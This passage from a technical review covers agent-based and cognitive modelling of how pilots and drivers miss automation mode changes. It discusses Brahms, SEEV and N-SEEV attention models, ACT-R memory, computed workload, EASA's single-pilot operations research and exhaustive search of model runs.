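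Building a Brahms model takes a lot of work. Brahms models rely on ethnography, in which researchers spend time with people at work and record what they do. For a model of the Apollo astronauts on the Moon, the designers compared the simulation with video, voice transcripts and the official procedures. The modeller also has to turn the observations into code. In Stocker's thesis, the code for a robot that helps a person with dementia at home is about thirty pages long.

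The best evidence that this effort can be worthwhile comes from Mission Control in Houston. NASA researchers observed the flight controllers who sent files to and from the International Space Station, modelled their work in Brahms, and turned the model into software that does the job. Ejenta's *Introduction* reports that the software, called OCAMS, has run around the clock since July 2008, has fully automated the controllers' work since 2012, and saves over $2 million a year. OCAMS shows that a practice model can capture routine work well enough to automate it, but it is weaker evidence that such a model would make mistakes where a person would.

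Observation can show that a pilot looked at the mode display, but not what the pilot concluded. Sierhuis and colleagues acknowledge that even the "objective facts" in a model are the modeller's interpretation. Nobody can observe how people use a system that doesn't exist yet, either. The designers modelled the operations of Victoria, a proposed robotic mission to look for ice on the Moon, although its ground team had no established practice to study.

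### What the modeller has to supply

A Brahms belief consists of an object, an attribute and a value, such as "autopilot, mode, on". An agent cannot believe that the autopilot is probably on, or that it is in one of two modes. A belief about someone else's belief has to be encoded as an attribute, such as "what the first officer thinks the mode is".

The modeller must define an attribute before any agent can have a belief about it. The behaviour of the Boeing 737's autopilot, for example, depended on the altitude at which it had begun its capture. If a modeller did not know this and left that altitude out, no simulated pilot could be wrong about it. The modeller also has to anticipate how a belief might go wrong, by giving a detectable a certainty below 100%, leaving the detectable out of a workframe or writing a mistaken thoughtframe. The simulation can then produce combinations that the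 modeller did not expect, such as a failed message during an unusually long activity.

Brahms has little psychology built in. Its designers drew on theories of how people's activities depend on their surroundings, but these theories don't predict how often a pilot will miss a green light turning grey. Agents forget only if the modeller writes a rule for it. Stocker notes that Brahms omits learning by design, which keeps agents more predictable but means they cannot become complacent through experience. The modeller also has to get estimates of attention and workload from outside Brahms.

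These omissions are partly deliberate. In *Multi-Agent Activity Modeling with the Brahms Environment*, Sierhuis explains that programs such as ACT-R and Soar model an individual's thinking in steps of a fraction of a second. Modelling a day in the life of ten people this way would take far too long. Brahms is meant for behaviour that lasts seconds or more, such as a pilot typing for a minute. It is not suited to modelling how the MD-88 captain turned the vertical speed wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode.

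Stocker assumes that professionals such as astronauts and nurses generally act in rational and explainable ways, but says that no model is guaranteed to represent a human in a given situation. The assumption of rational, explainable behaviour probably fits pilots better before a surprise than during one, when they may be under stress, so Brahms is better suited to modelling the period before the surprise.

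### Brahms in 2026

Brahms is still available, but there is little sign of active development. In 2026 Ejenta, which Sierhuis co-founded, was offering licences on request and said it used Brahms to monitor patients' health remotely. Ejenta's *Brahms Language Specification* (2009) still defines version 3.0 of the language, and *Changes* (2015), its log of software releases, is dated May 2015. The instructions for the add-on to Eclipse, a program for writing code, still refer to versions from about 2010.

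NASA's software catalogue restricts its copy of Brahms to federal employees and contractors, but according to Clancey's page, NASA also distributes it for academic purposes. Recent research that uses Brahms is hard to find.

The formal semantics makes this less of an obstacle. Hunter and colleagues worked with a Java simulator that follows the published rules, so researchers can study Brahms models without the original software. They would still need the models' code and the observations it was based on.

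## Modelling attention: which signals an operator misses

A fixed detection rate, like the Brahms pilot's 70%, makes every mode change equally likely to be noticed. Real pilots miss some changes far more often than others, depending on what else they are doing and what they expect to see. A pilot usually forms a belief about a change in the automation only if they look at the right display, take in what it shows and understand it. Looking is the easiest of these steps to measure, because researchers can track a pilot's gaze.

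### What pilots look at

On most airliners, the mode display is a narrow strip of abbreviations along the top of the main flight display. Randall Mumaw of Boeing, working with Nadine Sarter, Christopher Wickens and NASA's Ames Research Center, tested how well pilots monitor it (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers planted several events, such as a runway change before take-off that deleted the take-off speeds and left a gap in the programmed route. Three times, they replaced the displayed mode with a false one that was wrong for that phase of flight.

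Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report how often the pilots failed to look at a new mode within 20 seconds:

| Who or what changed the mode | Changes the pilots did not look at |
|---|---|
| The pilot | 34% |
| The automation, as the pilot would expect | 31% |
| The automation, less expectedly | 40% |

These pilots missed mode changes even though the display draws a green box around each new mode for the first ten seconds. They spent more time looking at the instruments that show how the aircraft is moving. During approaches on autopilot, they spent 14% of the time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, 9% at the airspeed, 7% at the altitude and 2% at the mode display.

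Björklund and colleagues found similar results in 2006, when six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator between Amsterdam and London. The crews did not look at 40% of the 418 mode changes with eye data. Company policy required them to check each new mode and call it out, but they made only 146 callouts, and in 114 of these the pilot spoke before looking. Presumably these pilots were announcing the mode they expected. In Brahms terms, the belief would have come from a thoughtframe rather than a detectable. Such a belief is correct as long as the automation does what the pilot predicts, but it is wrong in the cases that cause surprise.

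Even when pilots looked at the mode display, they often missed the problem. The 747 pilots looked at the false modes 31 times and called out an error once. In another event, the aircraft was cruising in VNAV ALT, a mode that would not start the descent automatically. Only 4 of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the words "VNAV ALT" and done nothing, and many pilots were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, suggest that the pilots either did not register which version of VNAV was on or did not know what it would do. They also warn that a pilot can stare at one thing while thinking about another, and can detect movement in peripheral vision without looking at it. Eye-tracking data therefore give only a rough idea of what a pilot believes.

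A second pilot helps less when both pilots watch the same instruments. In a study of 17 crews by Jarvis, which Mumaw and colleagues review, both pilots shifted their attention from the attitude indicator to the navigation display when the autopilot was on. If each pilot missed 40% of mode changes independently, the two together would miss 16%. Pilots who look at the same things at the same time will miss more than that, so a modeller should not treat the two pilots' misses as independent.

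### The SEEV model

Wickens's SEEV model predicts where an operator will look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, added it to MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates people at work. They give the probability of attending to an area of interest (AOI), such as one instrument, as

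P(AOI) = *s*·S − *ef*·EF + *ex*·EX + *v*·V.

The capital letters describe the display or event, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each factor guides the operator's eyes.

| Factor | Meaning | Score in MIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | How much an event stands out | 1 for a change that does not get brighter, 2 for one that does, 3 if it also moves, 4 if it flashes |
| Effort (EF) | How far the eyes must travel | The angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90°, up to a maximum of 1 |
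| Expectancy (EX) | How often something changes there | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1 |
| Value (V) | How much the area matters to current tasks | The importance of each task times the area's relevance to it, added up |

A lane-keeping icon that turns from green to grey would get the lowest salience score.

In this invented example, a pilot is flying by hand in turbulence with the automatic throttle on, and the throttle changes mode by itself. The pilot is looking at the navigation display. Keeping the aircraft steady has an importance of 0.8, and monitoring the automation has an importance of 0.2. The weight on salience is 0.25, so that a flashing light adds 1, and the other weights are 1.

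| | Attitude indicator | Mode display |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | no alert: 0 | a bright box appears: 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Effort | 18° away: 0.2 | 27° away: 0.3 |
| Expectancy | constant movement: 1 | no change expected: 0 |
| Value | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Total | 0 − 0.2 + 1 + 0.8 = **1.6** | 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = **0.4** |

The attitude indicator's total is much higher than the mode display's. When the box disappears after ten seconds, the mode display loses its salience and its total falls to −0.1. Making the new mode flash would raise that total to 0.9, which is still lower than the attitude indicator's. But if the air were calm enough for the attitude indicator's expectancy to drop to 0.333, its total would be 0.93, almost the same as the flashing mode display's.

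These totals can be negative, so they are scores rather than probabilities. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) describes a further step that chooses between areas at random, guided by the four factors. The modelled operator then occasionally looks at the mode display even when other areas score higher.

Before Gore and colleagues added SEEV, a MIDAS user had to enter the chance that a pilot would look at each display in each phase of flight, such as 30% for the captain's main flight display during approach. This works if the user already knows how pilots scan the cockpit, but the user has to revise the numbers whenever the cockpit or the task changes. SEEV calculates the numbers from the layout and the tasks.

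The user still has to supply the value of each task and display, which Mumaw and colleagues consider the most important factor. They note that the cockpit instruments that change most are also directly in front of the pilot, and that salience rarely varies much. A model can therefore predict a lot of scanning from the rate of change alone. Value, however, depends on what the pilot understands. Those three extra letters have very little value to a pilot who doesn't know that VNAV ALT prevents the descent. *Attune* (2026), which applies the same four factors to people who supervise robots, also notes that attention varies with a person's goals.

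### Predicting which events people miss

SEEV describes routine scanning. An extension called N-SEEV adds an event, such as a warning light, and calculates how long the simulated eyes take to reach it. The program simulates two looks per second and runs the scenario many times. A run counts as a miss if the eyes do not reach the event within 7.5 seconds.

Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) report in *NT-SEEV* that SEEV's predictions of where pilots looked in an automated 747 cockpit correlated at 0.85 with the real data. For a simpler experiment in which people had to notice new modes on a display, the correlations for noticing time and accuracy were above 0.95, but the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the model to fit that experiment.

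Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, then set it a harder test. They pooled 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. The researchers ran N-SEEV on three comparisons:

| Comparison | Share of events that pilots missed |
|---|---|
| A mildly unexpected event in the cockpit, or outside | 41%, or 23% |
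| An event outside that was a complete surprise, or mildly unexpected | 50%, or 23% |
| A complete surprise outside, with or without a "highway in the sky" display that draws the flight path as a tunnel | 55%, or 33% |

All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the real figures, and four were within 7. The correlation was 0.73, which is encouraging for a model of such rare events, but with only six data points a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test was also not fully independent, since Wickens and colleagues say they chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best correlation with these same studies.

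Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011), in *Modeling the Control of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, tested a related model on an alert-detection experiment. The model correctly predicted how the alert's colour, its distance from the point of gaze and moving clutter on the screen affected misses and response times.

None of these tests shows that the models can predict automation surprises. NASA's full report on the N-SEEV project leaves surprises from the flight computer out of its scenarios, on the grounds that they can happen at any point in a flight and already do. Noticing an event also doesn't guarantee a response. In a military command task, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) found that people noticed more events when a sound accompanied the visual cue, but were apparently no more likely to make a decision about them.

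### Attention and memory in ACT-R

A cognitive architecture is a general simulation of the human mind, to which a modeller adds the knowledge needed for a particular task. ACT-R, one of the most widely used, has separate modules for functions such as vision and memory. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) describes these modules as running in parallel under a central set of rules. Each cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting typically lasts 50 milliseconds, according to *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025).

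A BDI agent's rules can use any of its beliefs immediately. A pilot modelled in ACT-R first has to move its gaze to the mode display, identify the letters and retrieve their meaning from memory. Each step takes time, and retrieval can fail even if the pilot once knew what the letters meant.

Whether a memory comes back depends on its activation, which rises with use and fades with time. In the standard equation, the basic activation of a memory is

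*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^−*d*),

where each *t*ⱼ is the time since one occasion on which the person used the memory, and *d* is usually 0.5. Take Degani, who forgot that he had set his cruise control. Ten seconds after he set it, the memory would have had an activation of ln(10^−0.5) = −1.2. After ten minutes without a reminder, it would have fallen to −3.2. If the modeller's threshold for retrieval lies between the two, the simulated driver forgets, without any special rule for forgetting. Glancing at a status light would have added another term to the sum and kept the memory alive.

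Researchers have used ACT-R extensively to model drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reviews this work, including QN-ACTR, a version that predicts how a second task interferes with driving. Another version, which models situation awareness, predicted braking times better. According to the review, such architectures are valuable because they predict specific kinds of failure, such as those caused by overload, inattention or confused memories.

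The modeller still has to write the rules. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, object that a model like this cannot predict how people will adapt to a new design unless the modeller has already thought of the adaptation. This seriously limits its use for predicting how people will behave with automation they have not used yet.

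### Predicting a robot operator's surprise

*Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* (Reitter, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to predict surprise just before it happens. A person supervises a robot navigating an office, and an ACT-R model works out the route the person would have chosen. If the robot takes a different route, the system treats this as a potential surprise and has the robot explain itself, for instance by saying that it saw broken glass and planned a path around it.

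The model picks the straight line that gets the robot closest to its goal, repeats this from the end of that line, and backtracks if it gets stuck. It doesn't search for the shortest route. The researchers had already tested the model on computer-generated mazes and on the routes operators set for 4, 8 or 12 simulated rescue robots at a time.

Reitter and colleagues had not yet tested whether the model could predict surprise. In their experiment, 40 participants were to watch the robot while doing a second visual task. It compared four conditions: no explanations, explanations on request, constant explanations, and explanations only when the model detected a potential surprise. They expected people to do best at both tasks in the last condition, but the experiment was still running when they wrote. They also planned a second experiment with a robot that made mistakes, to see whether people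 would trust it only as much as it deserved.

Even a good result would leave some doubt about whether the model predicts surprise accurately, because useful explanations could improve performance even if they didn't arrive at moments of surprise. There are two reasons to expect errors. The model predicts the route a person would plan, but someone who has watched the robot for an hour may expect the robot to take a different one. The model also cannot detect whether the person is looking, and an operator absorbed in the second task won't be surprised by a detour they never see.

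### Joining attention to belief

Most belief-based agents use a much simpler account of attention, in which the agent either detects a change or doesn't. This can underestimate how often operators miss changes. The invented Brahms pilot had a 70% chance of detecting a change during each ten-second scan of the instruments. If the simulator makes a new random draw for each scan, that pilot will miss only 9% of changes after 20 seconds, whereas the real pilots in the 747 study did not look at 31% to 40% of changes.

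A modeller could lower the chance of noticing to 37% per scan, which gives 40% missed after 20 seconds. But the simulated pilot would then miss only 0.4% after two minutes. In the 747 study, the false modes stayed on the display for several minutes, and the eye data show that pilots looked at them on only about half of the 60 occasions. A pilot who has no reason to look at the mode display now will probably have none ten seconds later, so one pilot's successive misses are not independent.

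SEEV can represent this, because a low expectancy lasts until something changes it. MIDAS also divides perception into three levels, so an object in the cockpit can be undetected, detected or comprehended, depending partly on how long the simulated pilot looks at it. The pilot could therefore notice a mode change without learning the new mode. But these levels only describe what the pilot has seen. Explaining why a pilot reads "VNAV ALT" correctly and still expects to descend requires a mental model of the kind that Rushby used.

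Jokinen and colleagues come closest to combining attention with belief. Their simulated driver alternates between watching the road and doing a search task on a screen. While the driver looks at the screen, their belief about the road becomes less certain, until looking back is worth more than continuing the search. The model learns when to switch by trial and error rather than following a written rule. It predicts longer glances at the screen on straight roads than in bends, and still longer glances when lane centring is on. The researchers checked the predicted glance lengths against one dataset from a laboratory and one from real driving. Bai (2026), in *A Resource-Rational Principle for Modeling Visual Attention Control*, applies a similar approach to reading on smart glasses while walking.

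In Jokinen and colleagues' account, the driver is uncertain about the road, but not about whether lane centring is still on. A natural next step would be to make the driver uncertain about the mode too. Suppose a lane-keeping system switches itself off about once every ten minutes. A driver who last saw the green icon a minute ago should be e^−0.1, or about 90%, sure that the system is still on, and after ten minutes only 37% sure. Checking the icon becomes more valuable as the doubt grows. A driver who doesn't know that the system can switch itself off would remain 100% sure and have no reason to check. This gap in the driver's mental model would cause both the false belief that the system is still on and the failure to correct it.

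A joint model would need beliefs with degrees of certainty, which Brahms does not have. It would also need a scanning model that takes expectancy and value from those beliefs, and rules for what the operator concludes from a display. Testing it would take more than eye tracking. Mumaw and Billman recommend also recording what pilots do and say, and asking them afterwards how each mode works. These data would help show whether a pilot failed to look, failed to take in the mode or failed to understand it.

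## Computing workload from an agent model

SEEV scores how strongly each display attracts a pilot's eyes, but not how much the pilot has to do at the time. A pilot with too much to do may never look at the mode display. Stocker, Rungta and colleagues (2015), in *An Approach to Quantify Workload in a System of Agents*, cite a study that found workload management to be a factor in 23% of 324 aircraft accidents. They devised a way to calculate an operator's workload from a Brahms simulation, so that designers can look for overload before they build anything.

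### Why estimate workload before there is a prototype

Researchers often measure workload by asking people about it. With NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used questionnaire, people use a system and then rate it on scales such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Researchers can also record heart rate or eye movements, or measure how well people do a second task at the same time. All these methods require a person and something to operate. By the time a prototype exists, the designers have already settled most of what the operator will do, and changing it is expensive.

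A questionnaire given after a trial yields one rating for the whole trial, so a few seconds of overload in ten quiet minutes may not show up. A trial also covers only the situations the experimenters have time to stage. Stocker and colleagues argue that such trials are not enough for places as complex as a flight deck or an air traffic control room.

A simulation avoids these problems, but it can't show how hard a task feels to a particular person. An experienced pilot may take in several readings as one familiar pattern, while a novice works through them one by one. Stocker and colleagues therefore call their result potential workload, meaning the load the tasks would place on someone with the skill level assumed in the model.

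### Three sums

A Brahms agent perceives things, tests the guards of its workframes and carries out the workframes it chooses. Each of these gives one measure of workload. Perceptual workload is the effort of taking in signals, decision workload is the effort of choosing what to do next, and temporal workload is the effort of keeping several tasks going. For one agent at time point *i*, the formulas are:

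perceptual workload: *P*(*i*) = Σ isP(*b*)·*W*(*b*) + Σ isP(*a*)·*W*(*a*)

decision workload: *D*(*i*) = Σ *W*(*g*)

temporal workload: *T*(*i*) = Σ *W*(*t*)

total workload: *I*(*i*) = ζ·*P*(*i*) + η·*D*(*i*) + ι·*T*(*i*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b* | A change in one of the agent's beliefs at time point *i* |
| *a* | An activity that the agent is carrying out |
| isP | 1 if the belief change or activity involves perception, such as seeing or hearing, and 0 otherwise |
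| *g* | A workframe guard that comes out true |
| *t* | A workframe in progress, including any that the agent has interrupted and not yet resumed |
| *W* | The weight of an item, meaning how much mental effort it takes |
| ζ, η, ι | How much each category counts towards the total |

Each sum covers all the items of that kind at that moment. In this invented example, a pilot is a few miles from the runway:

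| Item | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot hears the first officer call out the height | perception | 2 |
| The pilot sees the airspeed | perception | 1 |
| The guard for "answer the first officer" is true | decision | 2 |
| The guard for "check the speed again" is true | decision | 1 |
| The guard for "extend the flaps" is true | decision | 2 |
| The pilot is flying the approach | task | 3 |
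| The pilot has broken off a call to air traffic control and still has to finish it | task | 2 |

Perceptual workload is 2 + 1 = 3, decision workload is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and temporal workload is 3 + 2 = 5. With ζ, η and ι all set to 1, as in the published examples, the total is 3 + 5 + 5 = 13.

The total of 13 has no unit. The weights only rank items against each other, so a designer can use the total to compare two moments or two designs, but not to decide whether a workload of 13 is too high.

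The definitions also omit some mental work. Guards that are false add nothing, so a pilot who considers and rejects an option has no more decision workload than one who never thought of it. Stocker and colleagues count only the guards of workframes, so an inference that the modeller writes as a thoughtframe apparently adds nothing to the agent's workload. This is a serious gap for studying automation surprise, because much of a surprised pilot's effort goes into working out what the automation is doing.

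The calculation runs alongside the simulation. A program lists all the activities, guards and workframes in the Brahms model and gives each a weight of 1, which an expert then adjusts. Because Brahms jumps from one event to the next, the method also fills in the moments between events. Otherwise a five-minute task would count no more toward the average than a two-second message.

### A driver reads a text message

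Stocker and colleagues first demonstrated the measures on a simulated driver approaching traffic lights, with a passenger, a radio, a navigation system and a phone in the car. They asked six drivers to rate the effort of each item from 0 (none) to 5 (very high) and used the average ratings as weights.

| Time point | What happens | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The driver keeps a steady speed and looks in turn at the road, the mirrors and the speedometer. | |
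| 9 | A text message arrives with a sound. | Auditory perceptual workload rises. |
| 10 | The driver decides whether to read it. | Decision workload rises to 7. |
| 10 to 15 | The driver reads the message while driving. | Decision and temporal workload are high. |
| 15 | The driver finishes reading. | All three measures drop. |
| 16 | The driver notices the traffic lights change. | Visual perceptual workload rises. |

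Decision workload stays high during the reading because the driver must keep choosing between stopping, watching the road, checking the mirrors and reading the speedometer. A single rating at the end of the drive would not have separated the moment of choosing from the reading.

The driver notices the lights just after putting the message aside. If the lights had changed at time point 12, a real driver might have missed the change because of the message, but the simulated driver's workload would not have affected whether the driver noticed it.

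### One pilot or two

Large airliners needed five crew members in the 1950s and two by the 1980s. Airlines and manufacturers have since looked into flying with one pilot to save money. In many proposals, someone on the ground helps the pilot through the busiest parts of the flight and may look after several aircraft at once.

Stocker and colleagues modelled the final approach, the last five miles or so before landing. An experienced pilot described the tasks and communications at six heights, from about 2,000 feet down to 40. In one version of the model, a first officer beside the pilot monitors the flight. In the other, an operator on the ground does this. The operator sees the same instrument readings but can't feel the aircraft move, so may ask the pilot for information that a first officer would not need. The two versions were designed to be otherwise nearly identical.

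The table gives the flying pilot's average workload over 12 simulated approaches:

| Workload | One pilot with ground support | Two pilots | Difference | Standard deviation with two pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 2.361 | 1.826 | 0.535 | 2.190 |
| Decision | 8.389 | 8.229 | 0.160 | 9.214 |
| Temporal | 2.612 | 2.534 | 0.078 | 1.075 |

All three averages are higher for the lone pilot. The perceptual difference is only about a quarter of the standard deviation, and the other two are marginal, with the decision difference less than a fiftieth of the standard deviation.

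These standard deviations seem mainly to reflect how much workload changes from moment to moment during an approach. They therefore show that a pilot's workload varies far more over time than between the two kinds of crew. They don't measure how much the averages varied from run to run, so a reader can't use them to judge whether another 12 runs would give the same result. A modeller could easily find out by running the simulation a thousand times.

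Averages can also hide the peaks that matter most. Temporal workload never exceeded 5 with either crew, but it reached 5 an average of 20.7 times per approach for the lone pilot and 16.7 times with two pilots. This 24% difference is the clearest sign that the lone pilot has more to handle at once. Perceptual workload peaked at an average of 18.5 for the lone pilot and 13.9 with two pilots. Stocker and colleagues do not report how much these figures varied between runs.

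Stocker and colleagues attribute the lone pilot's higher perceptual workload to extra conversation with the ground. But average auditory workload rose by only 0.075, and visual workload fell by 0.122 because the lone pilot had no first officer to look at. Together they fell slightly, while total perceptual workload rose by 0.535. More than half of the total perceptual workload is neither auditory nor visual, and Stocker and colleagues do not explain what it consists of. The program may have recorded some of the conversation without labelling it as auditory.

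### How far to trust the numbers

The direction of the result comes largely from how the researchers built the model. They gave the lone pilot the same tasks as before and a ground operator who sometimes asks more questions, so some extra communication was inevitable. The simulation can still help show when in the approach the extra load falls. In both versions, perceptual and temporal workload rose sharply between 500 and 200 feet, when the pilot was watching the instruments closely, slowing the aircraft and talking to several people. The comparison leaves out the ground operator's own workload, which could be the bigger problem if one operator has to help several aircraft at once.

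The weights came from one pilot for the approach and six drivers for the car. Another pilot might have given quite different weights. Stocker and colleagues did not test how much this would matter, although they could have rerun the same simulations with several pilots' weights to see whether workload was always higher for a pilot flying alone.

Computed workload also depends on how the modeller divides up the work. A modeller could write "prepare to land" as one workframe, or as three workframes for the flaps, the wheels and the brakes. If each workframe has the default weight of 1, the second version can have up to three true guards while the first has only one, although the pilot does the same things. An expert who notices this can correct for it when setting the weights.

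Stocker and colleagues gave the three categories equal weight and say they had no psychological theory behind this choice. With these weights, decision workload makes up 63% of the lone pilot's average total, even though the researchers explain that a pilot has few real choices on a normal approach. Decision workload hardly differs between the two crews, so it dilutes the differences in the other categories. The lone pilot's total is 13.36 and the flying pilot's total in the two-pilot crew is 12.59, a difference of 6%. Rescaling the categories so that each contributes equally to the two-pilot total increases the difference to 11%.

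Perceptual workload has a similar problem, because the formula adds up the load on each sense. If the weights are the same, two visual signals give the same total as one visual and one auditory signal. But according to the psychology that Stocker and colleagues draw on, people can take in sights and sounds largely independently, so two visual signals should compete more. A designer would have to look at the separate figures for each sense to spot this competition.

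In the model, nothing goes wrong during the approach, with no equipment failures, late runway changes or abandoned landings. A second pilot probably helps most when something does go wrong, so the small differences on a normal approach are weak evidence of how a lone pilot would cope with a difficult one.

Above all, nobody compared the results with the workload of real pilots, though Stocker and colleagues planned to do so later. Without that comparison, the method can point a designer to a busy moment, but it can't show that one pilot can cope with it.

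### From overload to a missed signal

Stocker and colleagues explain that a person under high workload may attend to fewer sources of information, fail to combine what they have perceived, and become less able to recognize an unexpected situation. Two pilots under high workload may also understand the situation differently from each other. In all these ways, an operator's beliefs may no longer match the facts.

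The program calculates workload from what the agent does and writes the results to a file, but a high workload never makes the agent slow down or miss anything. An agent with a total workload of 40 perceives as reliably as one with a total of 4. It also doesn't forget interrupted tasks, as a busy pilot might.

Overload would start an automation surprise by making the operator miss a mode change. Brahms can represent everything from the missed signal onwards, as the example of the pilot and the disconnected autopilot showed, but the chance of a miss stays the same however busy the agent is.

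Without this connection, workload can be a misleading warning of surprise. Suppose the autopilot disconnects and the pilot doesn't notice. The guard for flying by hand stays false, so no new task begins and the calculated workload is lower than for a pilot who noticed and took over. Workload rises only when the pilot discovers the problem, so a designer who looks only for peaks will miss the confusion that led to the surprise.

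A modeller could add the missing connection by making the chance of noticing depend on workload. For example, the pilot might have a 70% chance of detecting a mode change while the total is 10 or less, and a chance of 70% × 10/*I* above that. The chance would be 54% at a total of 13 and 27% at 26. This formula is invented, and finding a realistic one would require an experiment in which pilots faced the same mode changes at different workloads. A single formula for all signals would probably be wrong. If busy people attend to fewer sources, they are likely to give up the less important ones first, so a busy pilot should miss more changes on the mode display but hardly any on the attitude indicator. Attention models such as SEEV could represent this if workload changed how much effort a pilot was willing to put into looking around.

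*A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* (Stevens, Fisher and Frame, 2023) offers a partial solution using ACT-R, in which each module can handle only one request at a time. These limits help produce the simulated person's delays and errors, and workload is also estimated from the modules' activity. Workload and mistakes therefore have a common source in this model, whereas they are unconnected in the Brahms method.

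Researchers tested the model on a task based on intelligence analysis. Eight people had to identify a target, search for it on a screen, listen for it on several radio channels, and make a decision based on what they found. Each person did an easy and a hard version for 30 minutes. The model correctly ranked the four parts of the task by accuracy and by response time, and reproduced the slower responses in the hard version. It estimated workload at 1.06 for the hard version and 0.87 for the easy one.

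People's own ratings did not clearly support that estimate. Stevens and colleagues write that participants rated the hard version as slightly more demanding on NASA-TLX, but the averages they print are 59.0 for the hard version and 60.1 for the easy one. Either way, the difference was not statistically significant, and eight people are too few to tell which version people found more demanding. Stevens and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Jo and colleagues in which a weighted sum of ACT-R's activity predicted people's NASA-TLX scores on a set of laboratory tasks. The Brahms measures have not had this kind of check.

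The model still does not explain automation surprise. Its simulated operator works through the four parts of the task in a fixed order, so one part never distracts it from another. The operator's errors are wrong answers, such as a guess when it can't remember the rule for a decision. It has no beliefs about a machine that can change mode by itself, so missing a signal can't leave it with a false belief about the mode. A published agent model that covers the whole path from overload to surprise is hard to find.

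### Single-pilot airliners in 2026

Current EU rules require two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft.

Manufacturers have proposed two changes. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be aboard from take-off to landing, as in the model by Stocker and colleagues. EASA commissioned research on both proposals, and the research ended in 2025. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as flying with two pilots. Single-pilot operations would have to meet the same standard during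 take-off and landing as well.

Besides workload, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) emphasizes three other problems. Existing equipment cannot detect a pilot's incapacitation as reliably as a colleague can, nobody is there to check the lone pilot's actions, and the sleeping pilot may need up to 35 minutes after waking to become fully alert.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports experiments on pilots' workload, situation awareness and decision-making, both in normal flight and when something failed. The workload findings show why results from normal conditions are not enough to assess workload. In one experiment, pilots flying alone in the cruise rated their workload as no more than comfortably busy and reported being bored. In another, a passenger fell ill, and pilots who anticipated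 the extra work and called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. One lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew caught the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The agent model needs this kind of evidence, but these experiments covered the cruise rather than the final approach.

In the risk assessment, Rutten, Zon and Roelen assume that an aircraft with only one pilot at the controls would avoid collisions automatically. They warn that an unexpected manoeuvre could cause automation surprise and interrupt whatever the pilot was doing. With two pilots, one can deal with the surprise while the other keeps track of the flight.

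To get a single-pilot airliner certified, a manufacturer would also have to show that one person could handle the workload in every phase of flight (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*). That workload includes controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running and monitoring the aircraft's systems, and making command decisions. An agent model could help the manufacturer find when these tasks coincide, and so decide what to test with real pilots.

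EASA originally planned to decide on reduced crews in 2027. In January 2025 it moved the date to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) now lists the work on new rules as on hold, under a new title that refers to "smart cockpits" and no longer mentions smaller crews. EASA wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in normal flights with two pilots before it considers removing one of them.

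## Searching every course of events a model allows

Stocker and colleagues compared one pilot with two over 12 simulated approaches. Twelve runs may be enough for a rough average, but they are unlikely to reveal rare events. If a dangerous sequence has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, there is an 89% chance that it will not occur in any of the 12. A modeller would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Many surprises require several unlikely things to coincide, such as a failed message, a missed light and an unusually long task, so their probability may be even lower than 1%.

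Hunter and colleagues wrote a program that works through all the runs a Brahms model allows. It serves the same purpose as Rushby's search for mismatches between two small state machines. Because Brahms stores facts and beliefs separately, the program can look directly for mode confusion, such as a state where the autopilot is off but the pilot believes it is on.

### Three points of chance

Two runs that start from the same facts and beliefs can differ only where the simulator makes a random choice. Hunter and colleagues identify three such points:

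- a belief or fact has a chance of changing that is between 0% and 100%
- an activity can last any time between its minimum and maximum
- two or more workframes, or two or more thoughtframes, tie for the highest priority.

They ran their Java version of the Brahms simulator inside Java PathFinder, a tool that executes a Java program and can return to an earlier point and try a different choice. The simulator may execute millions of instructions between one random choice and the next, but the search doesn't branch there because the simulator can execute them in only one way.

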